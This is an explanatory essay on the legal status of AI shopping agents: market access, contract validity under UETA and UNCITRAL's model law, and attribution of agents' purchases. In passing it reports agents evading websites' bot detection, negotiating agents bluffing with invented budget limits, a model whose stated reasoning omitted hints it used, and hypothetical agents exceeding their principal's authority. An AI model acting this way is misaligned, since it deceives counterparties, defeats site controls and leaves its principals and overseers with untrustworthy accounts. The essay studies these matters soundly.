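# Should autonomous AI agents have the same market access rights as human buyers?

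## What market access means for a human buyer and for an AI agent

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out multi-step tasks without a human approving each step. Some agents now search for products, compare prices, fill in order forms and pay. The companies that build these agents want shops and websites to give them much the same access as people. Some retailers have opened their stores to agents, while others have blocked them or gone to court to keep them out.

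Suppose Maya's washing machine breaks, and before going to bed she tells an AI agent to buy a new one for at most $700. While she sleeps, the agent picks one on an online marketplace, accepts the marketplace's terms of service (the platform's contract with its users) and pays with her card. She finds the order confirmation in the morning.

Maya is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts, though a firm can also be a principal. The company that built or runs the agent is the agent provider. The marketplace is the platform, and the merchant whose washing machine she ordered is the seller. One company can fill several of these roles. A retailer with its own website is both platform and seller, and Amazon, which also supplies a shopping agent, can be platform, seller and agent provider at once. In law, an agent is normally a person or company with authority to act for someone else, and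 calling software an agent does not give it that legal status.

### What buying agents do at the end of 2026

Current products divide Maya's task in different ways. With Alexa for Shopping, the assistant in Amazon's own store, a customer can ask to buy a pair of headphones once they are 30% off. The assistant then watches the price and, as Amazon described it in October 2026, can complete the purchase with the customer's default payment method. When Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* tested the feature under the assistant's earlier name, Rufus, the shopper ticked a box marked "Auto Buy" and had 24 hours to cancel before the item shipped. The payment can happen overnight, but the shopper has already chosen the product and price and consented to the purchase. A separate button, "Buy For Me", has Amazon complete a purchase from another merchant's store, so Amazon acts as an agent provider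 on someone else's site.

With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent does more of the search but has less control over payment. OpenAI launched it in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects that users will later hand over whole purchases, as Maya does, within limits they set beforehand, such as a spending cap or a product category.

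Many shopping agents are cautious for legal as well as commercial reasons. Under the US statutes on electronic agents, a buyer may be able to undo a purchase if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct an error. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* (2026) gives this as a reason why many shopping agents still stop and ask. Other programs, such as OpenClaw, are less restrained and can operate a browser in which the user has already logged in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents of this type get past websites' bot detection.

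Far more people take shopping advice from AI than let it buy for them. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the last weekend of November. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction. On Black Friday, agents placed about one order in 6,150, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). That count may be low, since an agent using its user's browser can look like the user. But even if the true number were ten times higher, agents would have placed fewer than one order in 600.

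Part of the explanation is that agents often lack competence as shoppers. In a test that Wahba describes, the card network Visa sent 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console.

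Retailers have responded to AI agents in opposite ways, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reported in October. Walmart has partnered with Google's Gemini assistant, and Target lets customers find and buy its products through ChatGPT. Amazon blocks outside agents. It acted against Meta's assistant, Muse, almost as soon as Muse began shopping there, and it sued another developer in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. United Airlines announced in November that it would restrict agents on its digital platforms, including agents that come through travel agencies.

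### Three meanings of "market access"

In arguments about AI agents, "market access" can mean any of three things: the power to make a binding deal, entry to the place of sale, or the same price and terms that other buyers get. A buyer can have one without the others. For example, Maya's agent might reach the checkout and place an order that binds no one, or it might have the power to bind her but every shop might refuse to serve it.

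In most legal systems, an adult of sound mind has legal capacity, the power to make a contract and be bound by it, while a child's contracts are often void or can be cancelled. Capacity does not oblige any particular seller to deal with Maya. In English and American law, a price on a web page is usually only an invitation to customers to make an offer. Maya makes the offer when she places an order, and the seller can still decline it. For her agent, the equivalent question is whether an order it placed at three in the morning binds Maya and the seller to the sale.

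Human buyers have a weaker right of entry to a market than most shoppers suppose. In most legal systems, a private seller may refuse a customer even if the shop is open to the public. The English Court of King's Bench affirmed in 1793 that an ordinary business owner had no duty to take on work for whoever asked, according to the online journal Public Discourse (2022). The Iowa decision *Bowlin v. Lyon* stated the same general rule in 1885, and it remains the starting point in the United States. *Prohibiting Sexual Orientation Discrimination in Public Accommodations*, a comment in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review, describes the modern presumption that a business need not serve anyone "unless required to do so by express statutory command."

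One old exception is the common law rule that innkeepers and common carriers (businesses that carry the public for hire) had to serve all comers. New York's Civil Rights Law still makes it a crime for either to turn away a guest or passenger "without just cause or excuse" (*Innkeepers and carriers refusing to receive guests and passengers*, New York State Senate). Anti-discrimination statutes cover much more of ordinary trade. Rabiner's *Have You Reserved Your Right to Refuse Service?* lists race, religion, national origin, disability and sex among the grounds on which US businesses may not refuse people, and adds that California's Unruh Civil Rights Act prohibits arbitrary discrimination more generally. Some consumer law goes further. The French Consumer Code forbids a trader to refuse a sale to a consumer without a legitimate reason, and a 2018 European Union regulation stops traders from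 shutting customers out of a website because of their nationality or place of residence. Competition law can also limit a refusal, mainly where the seller is dominant or acts together with its rivals.

These rules protect people and mostly concern who the customer is. A shop that turned Maya away for her religion would violate them. They apply much less clearly to a shop that turns away all shopping software, whoever sent it, but lets Maya order the machine herself. A disabled customer who cannot use the site without an agent might have a better argument. United's policy illustrates the distinction. An airline is a common carrier, but its duty to carry a passenger does not obviously include a duty to let her software book the seat.

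A human buyer has no general right to the same price and terms as another customer, even for the same product at the same time. Sellers haggle, give discounts to students, reward loyalty cards and send coupons to people who have abandoned a shopping cart. The court in *Bowlin v. Lyon* put this freedom alongside the freedom to choose customers, saying that a private trader may "make such bargains as he is able to make". Statutes limit this freedom too. In 1985 the Supreme Court of California held that a car wash could not charge women less than men on "ladies' day", because the Unruh Act covers discounts as well as admission. Other rules set minimum terms for every consumer, such as the 14 days in which a buyer in the European Union may withdraw from most online purchases.

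Giving agents the same rights as humans would therefore grant them less than it seems. Humans have a firm power to contract, but only a limited right to be served and little protection against paying more than someone else. Many shops could still refuse an agent that had exactly those rights. People who campaign for agents usually want a more specific rule, that a seller who would serve Maya should not refuse her or charge her extra merely because she sent software.

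The comparison also depends on which human one picks. An agent could be compared with Maya shopping for herself or with a friend who has borrowed her password. Many platforms forbid password sharing, and Pattison and colleagues, who favour broad access for agents, do not dispute that a platform may in principle stop a user from passing her access to another person. An agent with all of Maya's rights would then have more rights than her friend. Whether that is an anomaly depends on how much the agent resembles a friend and how much it resembles a browser, and the two sides in the access dispute disagree about this.

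### Delegated access and own-account agents

In every product described above, the agent's access is delegated, meaning that it has access only because its principal does. Alexa for Shopping charges the customer's default payment method, and ChatGPT Wallet charges a card the user has added. In *Delegation Rights*, an economic study of who should control the use of agents inside online accounts, Zhang and Xu (2026) define the right to delegate access as a user's power to let software operate her existing account for her, provided that this power is "revocable, identity-preserving, scope-limited, and mode-specific".

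In Maya's case, the definition means that she can withdraw the agent's authority. The order goes through in her name, so the marketplace does not gain a new customer. The agent can do only what Maya could do in the account herself, and it loses access if the marketplace closes her account. "Mode-specific" means that the right covers how she uses an account she already has, by hand or through software, and does not entitle her to an account. Zhang and Xu contrast this with the more familiar dispute in which an outside developer seeks access to a platform on its own behalf.

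Pattison and colleagues reach a similar position from the philosophy of delegation and the law of agency. On their account, the principal exercises her own entitlement through the delegate, which does not assert a new one. The same reasoning limits what the agent may do. If Maya's agent used its visit to the marketplace to collect training data for its provider, it would be acting outside the task she gave it, and her permission to shop would no longer cover its conduct.

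An own-account agent, by contrast, would be an AI agent that buys, owns and owes in its own name, with no principal behind it. If it bought a washing machine, the machine would belong to the agent, and if the payment failed, the seller could pursue only the agent. Software with its own wallet and budget is not an own-account agent if a person or company answers for its debts. An own-account agent could not rely on the argument from delegation, because it would have no human entitlement to exercise. Its claim to market access would have to rest on some form of legal personhood or on a new rule made for the purpose.

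### Three options for delegated agents

For agents that do have a principal, there are three main options.

Under equal access, a seller must let an agent do whatever the buyer it represents could do in person. If Maya could buy the washing machine at the sale price, the seller could not refuse her agent or charge it more because it is software.

Under differentiated terms, a seller may admit agents but set conditions, limits or prices that human buyers do not face. The marketplace might cap how many pages Maya's agent can load in a minute, require a safety certificate from the agent's provider, or add a fee.

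Under principal disclosure, an agent must reveal that it is an agent and who, or what kind of party, it is buying for. Maya's agent might have to give her name, or only proof that a verified adult has authorised the purchase.

Published proposals tend to mix these. Pattison and colleagues start from a strong presumption in favour of delegated access, but they would require agents to identify themselves and let platforms restrict them where there is a concrete risk that no milder measure would deal with. Where a person could have browsed anonymously, her agent could show that it is authorised without naming her. Zhang and Xu model three regimes. In the first, the platform may exclude agents at its discretion, and in the second, the user has a protected right to send them. The third, certified delegation, falls between these two. It gives a protected right of entry to agents that meet set requirements,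 such as those on security and record-keeping, and lets the platform refuse any others.

Equal access and differentiated terms conflict when they apply to the same issue. For example, differentiated terms would let a marketplace charge Maya's agent a fee that Maya would not pay, and equal access would forbid it. Principal disclosure is compatible with both. A marketplace required to admit the agent on Maya's terms could still be entitled to know that it is dealing with software, and a marketplace free to set different terms could use that knowledge to decide which to offer.

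## Contracts that no human has read: validity, capacity and assent

A contract needs an offer, a matching acceptance and parties with legal capacity. Common law countries also require consideration, meaning each side must give or promise something in return. Maya's purchase has consideration, since she pays and the seller ships a washing machine. The offer and acceptance are harder to identify. Her agent sent the order at three in the morning, and the marketplace's software confirmed it a moment later. No human wrote the order or read the confirmation before the deal was complete.

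Courts met a simpler version of this problem with automatic ticket machines. In the English case *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by putting money in. The machine does not have to intend anything, because its owner showed an intention to sell by setting it up. But Maya's agent had more latitude. The owner of a ticket machine knows what it will sell and at what price, whereas Maya did not know which washing machine her agent had bought until she read the confirmation.

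### Statutes on contracts made by machines

By the 1990s, many companies used electronic data interchange, in which one firm's computer sends purchase orders to another's. A firm that regretted an order could argue that nobody there had agreed to it, and legislators set out to block that argument.

The main text in the United States is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws for the states to enact. It defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated tool that someone uses to take or respond to a step in a deal "without review or action by an individual". Maya's agent and the marketplace's checkout software both appear to meet this definition.

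Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. This covers Maya's order if software accepted it. The section also applies when an electronic agent deals with a person, such as a small merchant who reads the order and accepts it by hand. The Commissioners explain in their official comment that nobody can avoid such a contract by arguing that no human intended it when it was formed, because the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

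The law firm Proskauer sees a difficulty in that last phrase, because the person who programs an AI agent is usually not the person who uses it. Maya wants a good washing machine for under $700, but the agent provider might have programmed the agent to favour a commercial partner's goods. Proskauer doubts that this discrepancy would let a user shift responsibility for the purchase to the programmer, but expects harder cases if the user's and programmer's interests diverge further.

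Section 14 removes one objection to a contract's validity and leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. American courts generally ask whether a website gave the user reasonable notice of its terms and whether she did something to accept them. Maya saw no notice of the marketplace's terms of service, and her agent clicked "I agree". The Commissioners' comment includes an example of a binding click, but in that example a person clicks after having a chance to see the conditions. Section 14 does not address whether notice to the software counts as notice to Maya.

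The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted UETA, generally with only minor changes. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, for example, repeats the rule on electronic agents word for word.

The federal E-SIGN Act followed in 2000. Under section 101(h), a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The section does not provide a test for attribution. If a thief's software ordered the washing machine with Maya's stolen card, section 101(h) would not make her a party to the sale.

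New York's own Electronic Signatures and Records Act gives electronic records the same force as paper ones but does not mention electronic agents. A New York appellate court has regarded E-SIGN's equal treatment of electronic contracts as part of state law, and Proskauer suggests that a New York court might also apply E-SIGN's rule on electronic agents or look to UETA for guidance. Maya's order would probably be valid in New York too, though the legal authority for it is less explicit.

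Australia reaches much the same result. Under section 15C of its Electronic Transactions Act 1999, added in 2011, a contract formed through automated message systems is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each step or the resulting contract. The section follows a 2005 United Nations convention on electronic communications.

These older laws come from a time when most trading software followed fixed rules. In July 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that expressly covers more than such software. Article 1 defines an automated system as a computer system that can carry out actions "without the necessary review or intervention of a natural person". The system may be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input, or non-deterministic. Maya's agent is non-deterministic, since the same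 instruction on another night might have led to the choice of a different washing machine. In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the word "necessary" keeps a system within the definition even if a human supervises it.

Under article 5, a court may not treat a contract as invalid or unenforceable "on the sole ground" that no human checked or took part in the steps that formed it. The same rule covers single actions, such as an automated offer or an automated rejection of an insurance claim. A contract could still fail on other grounds, such as an agreement between the parties that a human must approve it, or a consumer law that restricts automated sales. Article 7 deals with whose action an output counts as, and article 8 deals with outputs that nobody expected.

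Countries have been slow to adopt the 2024 model law. UNCITRAL's table of states that have enacted its model laws (2026, 1 September edition) has no column for it and so records no enactments, although a state may still have borrowed from it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new template to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's more recent model laws. The precedent is encouraging, since more than 90 states had enacted UNCITRAL's 1996 law on electronic commerce by the time it adopted the 2024 one. For now, a court asked about Maya's agent would most likely apply one of the older statutes, none of which excludes non-deterministic software.

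### Why the software needs no legal capacity

None of these laws requires a program to have legal capacity, because none of them makes it a party. UETA defines a transaction as something that occurs between two or more persons, and its list of persons includes individuals, companies, trusts and public agencies, but not software. The Commissioners describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. The parties to the sale are therefore Maya and the seller, and any question about capacity concerns them.

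If a 16-year-old orders the washing machine, she is a party to the contract. In most US states she can cancel it, though the adult seller cannot, because the law protects her from her own inexperience. An adult who orders it while drunk is also a party. Under the usual American rule, he can cancel if the other side had reason to know that he could not understand the deal or act reasonably. Both rules protect people who would otherwise owe money, so Maya's agent, which never owed anything, does not need them.

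American law treats human agents similarly. An adult can send a 15-year-old boy to buy a washing machine, and the boy's agreement will bind the adult, even though the boy could cancel a purchase he made for himself. The principal's capacity is what matters. By the same reasoning, if Maya were 15, she could cancel the order however competent her AI agent was. Sellers therefore have good reason to want assurance that an agent is ordering for an adult.

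UNCITRAL avoided the word "autonomous" and wrote of a system's "actions" rather than its "decisions", so that nobody would infer that the software has a will of its own. UETA's drafters were less sure that this view of software would last. They treated a program as a tool because a tool has no independent volition, but they foresaw that AI might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

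Such a development would weaken the drafters' justification more than their rule. Section 14 applies because no individual reviewed the transaction, whether the program follows a script or devises its own strategy. A judge who came to believe that software had some volition might want a better reason for calling it a tool, but would still have no way under UETA to make it a party.

### Toomey's argument about "zombie contracts"

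A legislature can make a deal valid without showing that it deserves enforcement. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, argues that some deals between machines don't deserve it. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no mental states. Toomey treats large language models as zombies and uses them to attack a strict version of the "objective theory" of contract. Under that theory, an agreement depends on what the parties say and do, not on what they privately intend.

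The contracts scholar David Hoffman, in *Agentic...Zombies?*, recounts Toomey's central example. One language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000, and another replies that it has a deal. The argument then runs as follows:

1. On the strict objective theory, there is a contract if the exchange would look like an agreement to a reasonable observer.
2. The exchange between the two models would look like an agreement.
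3. The models have no intentions, so it is doubtful that their words mean anything, or at least anything that people have reason to care about.
4. All the good reasons for enforcing contracts refer to the mental states of persons.
5. Courts therefore have no reason to enforce the models' deal, and a theory that would enforce it must be wrong.

Toomey uses two rival views in the philosophy of language to support the claim about meaning. The first holds that to mean something is to try to communicate it, which a language model does not do. The second holds that a well-formed sentence has a literal meaning whoever produces it. Toomey argues that even supporters of the second view think a string of words needs an intentional source somewhere before it counts as communication. Clouds that happened to drift into the shape of a sentence, for example, would not communicate anything.

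The claim about enforcement rests on the usual justifications for contract law. The state enforces a promise because a person chose to make it (autonomy), or to protect someone who believed the promise and acted on it (reliance). Two language models that are not acting for anyone make no choices of the relevant kind and are not let down when a deal falls through.

Toomey's alternative to having courts inquire into everyone's private thoughts comes from the late legal scholar Lawrence Solan, who understood the objective theory as a rule of evidence. On Solan's reading, courts want to enforce real agreements, but they judge by outward signs because they cannot observe minds and because a party who regrets a deal has a strong incentive to lie about what he meant.

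Toomey also accepts that people can build a machine's output into a contract. Two traders might agree to be bound by whatever price a model produces, and a court could enforce that agreement. Maya's purchase fits this pattern only loosely. She and the seller had not dealt with each other before, and her agent accepted the marketplace's terms. The human choices behind the sale were Maya's decision to send an agent with a $700 limit and the seller's decision to connect its stock to an automatic checkout.

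### The objective theory and the deployment of agents

American students learn the objective theory from *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. Over drinks in a restaurant, Zehmer used the back of a bill to write out an agreement to sell Lucy his farm for $50,000, and he and his wife signed it. He later said that he had been drunk and joking. The court found that he had been sober enough to understand what he was doing, so he had the capacity to contract. It also held that the "mental assent of the parties is not requisite" for a contract. Zehmer had to sell because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious.

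In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) apply this reasoning to AI. They argue that contract law requires an outward sign of agreement that a court can attribute to a party "who can bear responsibility", and has never required the thing that physically produces the acceptance to have a mind. When a firm or shopper deploys a system to make purchases, that decision supplies the intention the law needs. On this account, Maya agreed to buy a washing machine when she sent the agent to get one, and the agent filled in the details.

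Those details can go well beyond what the principal had in mind. Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between two AI agents with opposed goals, and all of them ended in agreement. The agents came up with contract terms that their instructions had not mentioned, and they bluffed, for example by inventing budget limits. Gervais and Nay take this as support for binding the principal, since agency law already makes people who delegate discretion bear the risk of how an agent uses it. The experiment shows that a principal cannot foresee every term, but who ought to bear the risk is a judgement about fairness and incentives that it cannot settle.

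The experiment also contains 100 examples of Toomey's zombie contracts. The agents agreed on 100 licences, but no one is obliged to supply any software. Gervais and Nay's own theory explains why: no party had sent the agents to trade, so a court could not attribute the agreements to anyone. The standard American definition of an agreement, which UETA's drafters quote from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, likewise refers to assent "on the part of two or more persons". A defender of the objective theory can therefore refuse to enforce a deal between models that act for no one, without looking for mental states.

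This weakens Toomey's refutation, because few lawyers hold the theory so strictly that they would enforce a deal without parties. Toomey could ask why persons matter, if not because they have minds. Companies complicate that reply, since they are legal persons that make contracts without minds of their own. But companies act through people, own property and can pay damages, while the two models in the widget example have no such connection to anyone.

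### Hoffman's replies

Hoffman largely agrees with Toomey about the theory but disagrees about the cases that will reach court. Those cases will involve agents that people have deployed, and Hoffman gives several reasons for enforcing the agents' deals.

One reason is statutory. Section 14 of UETA is law in 49 states, so an argument that courts should not enforce contracts formed by electronic agents implies that 49 legislatures made a mistake. Even if they did, judges have to apply the statute. Hoffman goes further and reads section 14 as attributing everything an agent does to its deployer, which is a stronger claim than the text supports. UETA's prefatory note states that a machine's actions will bind its user, but section 14 itself provides only that a contract "may be formed", and the note leaves the attribution of records to other law. The statute also concerns electronic agents "of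 the parties", so it defeats Toomey's argument in Maya's case but does not cover two models with no parties behind them.

Another reason is reliance. A supplier who has shipped the widgets loses something if the buyer can back out. This reason holds even on Toomey's premises, because the supplier is a person, or employs people, who believed there was a deal. But reliance does not always justify enforcing the whole bargain. Suppose Maya cancels at breakfast, before anyone at the seller has seen the order or packed the machine. The seller has hardly relied on the sale, and compensation for its actual costs would come to almost nothing, so holding Maya to the purchase would need another justification.

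Hoffman's point about strategic denial partly fills that gap. If "my agent did it, not me" were a good defence, people would send out agents freely and keep only the deals they liked. Maya could have her agent buy a washing machine overnight, then disown the order if the price had fallen by morning. Companies would have even more to gain, and Hoffman notes that AI providers already disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of their products' output. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, which had argued that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements.

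Solan's evidentiary reading was also meant to address the danger of strategic denial. A court that rejects Zehmer's claim that he was joking has the same reason to distrust a buyer who claims, after the price drops, that she never really agreed. Toomey's preferred account of contract therefore supports enforcing most purchases by deployed agents, including Maya's, since she wanted a washing machine for at most $700 and got one.

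### Which deals each argument covers

Toomey is right about deals with no person behind them, such as a simulation, a test run or two models left talking to each other. The argument would also apply with some force to an agent trading on its own account, because it would have no principal whose choice could stand in for its own. Anyone proposing to give software legal capacity would have to answer that argument. Gervais and Nay and Hoffman have the better case on ordinary delegated purchases, in which an agent buys the kind of thing a person sent it to buy, within the limits she set.

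The argument from Maya's intention weakens as the terms move further from her request. She intended to buy a washing machine but had not thought about the clause in the marketplace's terms that sends disputes to arbitration. But people who shop for themselves rarely read such clauses either, and courts often enforce them if the site gave reasonable notice. A rule that freed Maya from every term she had not considered would give her more protection than a shopper gets after clicking "I agree" without reading.

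Hoffman thinks that neither theory handles cases well when the principal authorised the agent but not the particular transaction. In one of Hoffman's examples, a company's purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the staff accept the goods and pay the invoices without noticing the clause. The company clearly meant to use the agent but not to accept the clause. Lawyers would turn to the doctrines of authority and ratification (approval after the event), which courts developed for human employees.

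In *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents*, Hoffman argues against Gervais and Nay that ambiguous terms raise a different problem. The objective theory is better at settling whether someone is bound than what she is bound to. Even *Lucy v. Zehmer* has a subjective side, because Lucy could not have enforced a deal that he himself took for a joke. When a contract's words can have two meanings, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood by them. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case, the contract was for cotton arriving on a ship called Peerless. Two ships had that name, and the buyer was not bound because each side could have meant a different one.

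If two agents made such a deal overnight, neither principal would have had any ship in mind. A court could examine the agents' logs, but Hoffman doubts that would help. Records of an agent's instructions and actions can be reliable, but its stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached the result. In a 2025 Anthropic study that Hoffman cites, when hints changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers, the model acknowledged them only about a quarter of the time. An agent questioned months later would compose a new explanation, and might give a different one the next day. Hoffman suggests that the parties could agree beforehand to give the agents' reasoning no weight in interpreting their contract, except in matters such as fraud and disputes over an agent's authority.

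## Whose act, whose knowledge and whose mistake

Maya asked her agent for one washing machine at no more than $700 and said nothing about service plans. Suppose the agent gets the order wrong. She might wake to a confirmation for seven machines at $650 each, or $4,550 in all. Or the agent might have bought one machine for $590 and added a two-year service plan for $90.

Neither deal fails merely because no human reviewed it. But the order may still not be Maya's act, and even if it is, she may be able to get out of it. Attribution is the legal rule for deciding whose act a machine's action counts as, and there are two main theories of it.

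### The tool theory and the agency theory

On the tool theory, whatever a system does is the act of the person who uses it. An order from Maya's software is hers, just as a letter typed on her typewriter would be. The seller does not have to ask what she told the software. Maya would owe $4,550 in the first case and have a service plan in the second, unless a separate rule, such as the law of mistake, released her.

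On the agency theory, a court would treat the software like a person who shops for someone else. The deal would bind Maya only if the agent had authority to make it, or if she ratified it afterwards. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked and whatever else it can reasonably infer that she wants. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), it has apparent (or "ostensible") authority when the principal has represented to a third party, by words or conduct, that the agent has authority, and the third party has reasonably relied on that.

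*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example of inferred authority. A manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive option, because the manager stressed the deadline and gave no instructions about cost.

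A friend Maya sent to the shop would have no actual authority to buy seven machines. The service plan is a harder case. It fits her budget, but unlike choosing a courier, buying a plan wasn't necessary to get her a washing machine.

Apparent authority might still bind Maya. She gave the agent her login and card, and a seller could argue that by doing so she presented every order from her account as her own. The seller must have reasonably believed that she authorized the order. The argument is strong for the service plan, since shops routinely sell such plans at checkout, but weaker for seven washing machines going to one home address.

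Maya could also become bound by ratifying the purchase. If she sold the six spare machines at a profit, she could not then tell the seller that she had never agreed to buy them. American agency law generally does not let a principal ratify only part of a transaction, so installing even one of the machines could be risky before she and the seller had agreed what would happen to the rest.

The theories differ most when an agent exceeds its authority and the principal is not liable. The seller can usually claim against a human agent. Software has no money and nobody can sue it, so the seller would bear the loss unless it had a claim against the agent provider. A seller cannot see what Maya told her agent, but under the agency theory it would bear the risk that the order exceeded her instructions.

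### Why most lawyers do not treat software as an agent

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American case law, takes the tool view. It describes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and holds that a program cannot be a principal or an agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) calls this the apparent consensus, but notes that the *Restatement* qualifies its position with "at present" and cites only one article in support. Some scholars disagree. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for example, suggest that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as software becomes more autonomous.

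The main objection, which Desai and Riedl make, is that software cannot agree to anything, whereas a legal agency begins when one person agrees to act for another and under the other's control. They add that agency law disciplines agents through the threat of losing pay, paying damages or becoming personally liable for a deal, and that software is unaware of such threats. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, raises the more practical problem that a principal can escape liability for acts outside an agent's authority. Agency law would therefore help victims least when a system had gone beyond its user's direction, which is when they most need someone to hold responsible.

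Both works nonetheless present agency law as useful for thinking about how to build these systems. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens". Instructions to an agent are always incomplete, so under agency law a human agent should interpret them as the principal would want and sometimes ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their principals' goals, which would make them more likely to seek clarification. Maya's agent could have messaged her about the service plan, but she was asleep, and an agent that checks every detail saves its principal little work.

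Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. In one of their examples, a historian asks an agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent tries to buy a rare book that two pricing programs have bid up to $24 million, but the card company declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. They argue that spending limits, alerts and identity checks can restrict software more tightly than the fear of a lawsuit restricts a human.

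Such controls work better against absurd errors than against ordinary ones. Maya's credit limit might well allow $4,550. A $700 cap would block a single order for seven machines, but if it applied to each purchase separately, it would allow seven orders at $650. A cap of that size would not block the service plan either. Desai and Riedl also point to chargebacks, in which the card company reverses a payment the customer disputes. A chargeback would return Maya's money for the time being, but it would not settle whether she owed it, and the seller could still pursue her for the price.

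### UNCITRAL's rules on attribution and surprise

UNCITRAL's 2024 model law applies a modern version of the tool theory by default. Under article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action, for instance by accepting a platform's rules. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". UNCITRAL explains in its guide that this is the person with the strongest link to the action. A court may look at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action itself, who benefited, the type of contract, and the usual practice of the parties or the trade.

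One of those factors partly supports attributing Maya's order to the agent provider, which controls much more of the system than she does. But she deployed it, and it was shopping for her. The guide also explains that attribution under article 7 does not depend on who operates the system, since the operator may be a company that merely offers it as a service. Both orders would almost certainly be attributed to her, even if she did not know about the individual steps. Article 7 expressly rules out the defence that the outcome was a surprise.

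Attribution in this sense is narrower than liability. It assigns an output to a person rather than to the machine, and other law then decides the legal consequences. Article 7 does not change agency law, so if Maya had been using the software on behalf of her mother, agency law would decide whether the contract bound her mother. The model law also leaves open any claim that Maya has against the provider. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for dividing tort liability, illustrates such a claim with a user who asks an agent to network for the Davos summit, only for the agent to commit the user to a sponsorship payment. Under the proposal, the developer or deployer may be liable if the agent could make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step suited to the risk. A user who had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to pay might recover less. Maya's provider would be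 in a similar position to the developer if it let its agent buy seven large appliances without asking.

Article 8 is the escape, and UNCITRAL printed all of it in square brackets to show that countries can leave it out. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if two conditions are met:

1. The person to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it.
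2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that this person did not expect it.

The rule covers odd results from a system that works as designed, as well as bugs, transmission errors and outside interference. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or agreed only to fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the start.

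Maya has a good case on the seven machines. She could not reasonably have expected them, and a seller that received such an order from a household ought to have suspected a mistake. She might lose if the marketplace also served landlords and launderettes and nothing in her account showed that she was buying for a household. Her case on the service plan is weaker, because shoppers know that stores push these plans and the seller would have had no reason to think from the order that she did not want one. She would probably have to keep the plan unless consumer law let her cancel it, for example under the European Union's 14-day right of withdrawal.

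The guide leaves some doubt about what relief Maya would get. A party can use article 8 to deny that there is a contract at all or that it includes a particular term. If quantity is such a term, a court might reduce the order from seven machines to one, which would suit both sides. It might instead treat the whole order as unexpected and leave Maya without a washing machine.

Under article 10, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise. The drafters considered requiring operators to make sure their systems complied with the law, but dropped the idea because an operator may not be a party to the contract. According to UNCITRAL, article 10 is also meant to cover breaches of contract. If the seller's software cancelled Maya's order after taking her money, the seller could not defend itself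 by blaming the software.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal reached a similar result without any special statute. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation. The case is good authority against disowning one's software, but it does not decide whether a shopper must pay for what her own agent orders, because the chatbot gave false information and did not conclude a purchase.

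### Does UETA let a buyer undo her agent's mistake?

Under section 9 of UETA, the US model statute, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone can prove this "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure worked, so the marketplace could point to Maya's login as evidence that the orders came from her. The section does not specify when a program's act is also its user's, but the drafters regarded an electronic agent as its user's tool. On that view, both orders are Maya's. Their legal effect then depends on the circumstances, any agreement between the parties, and other law.

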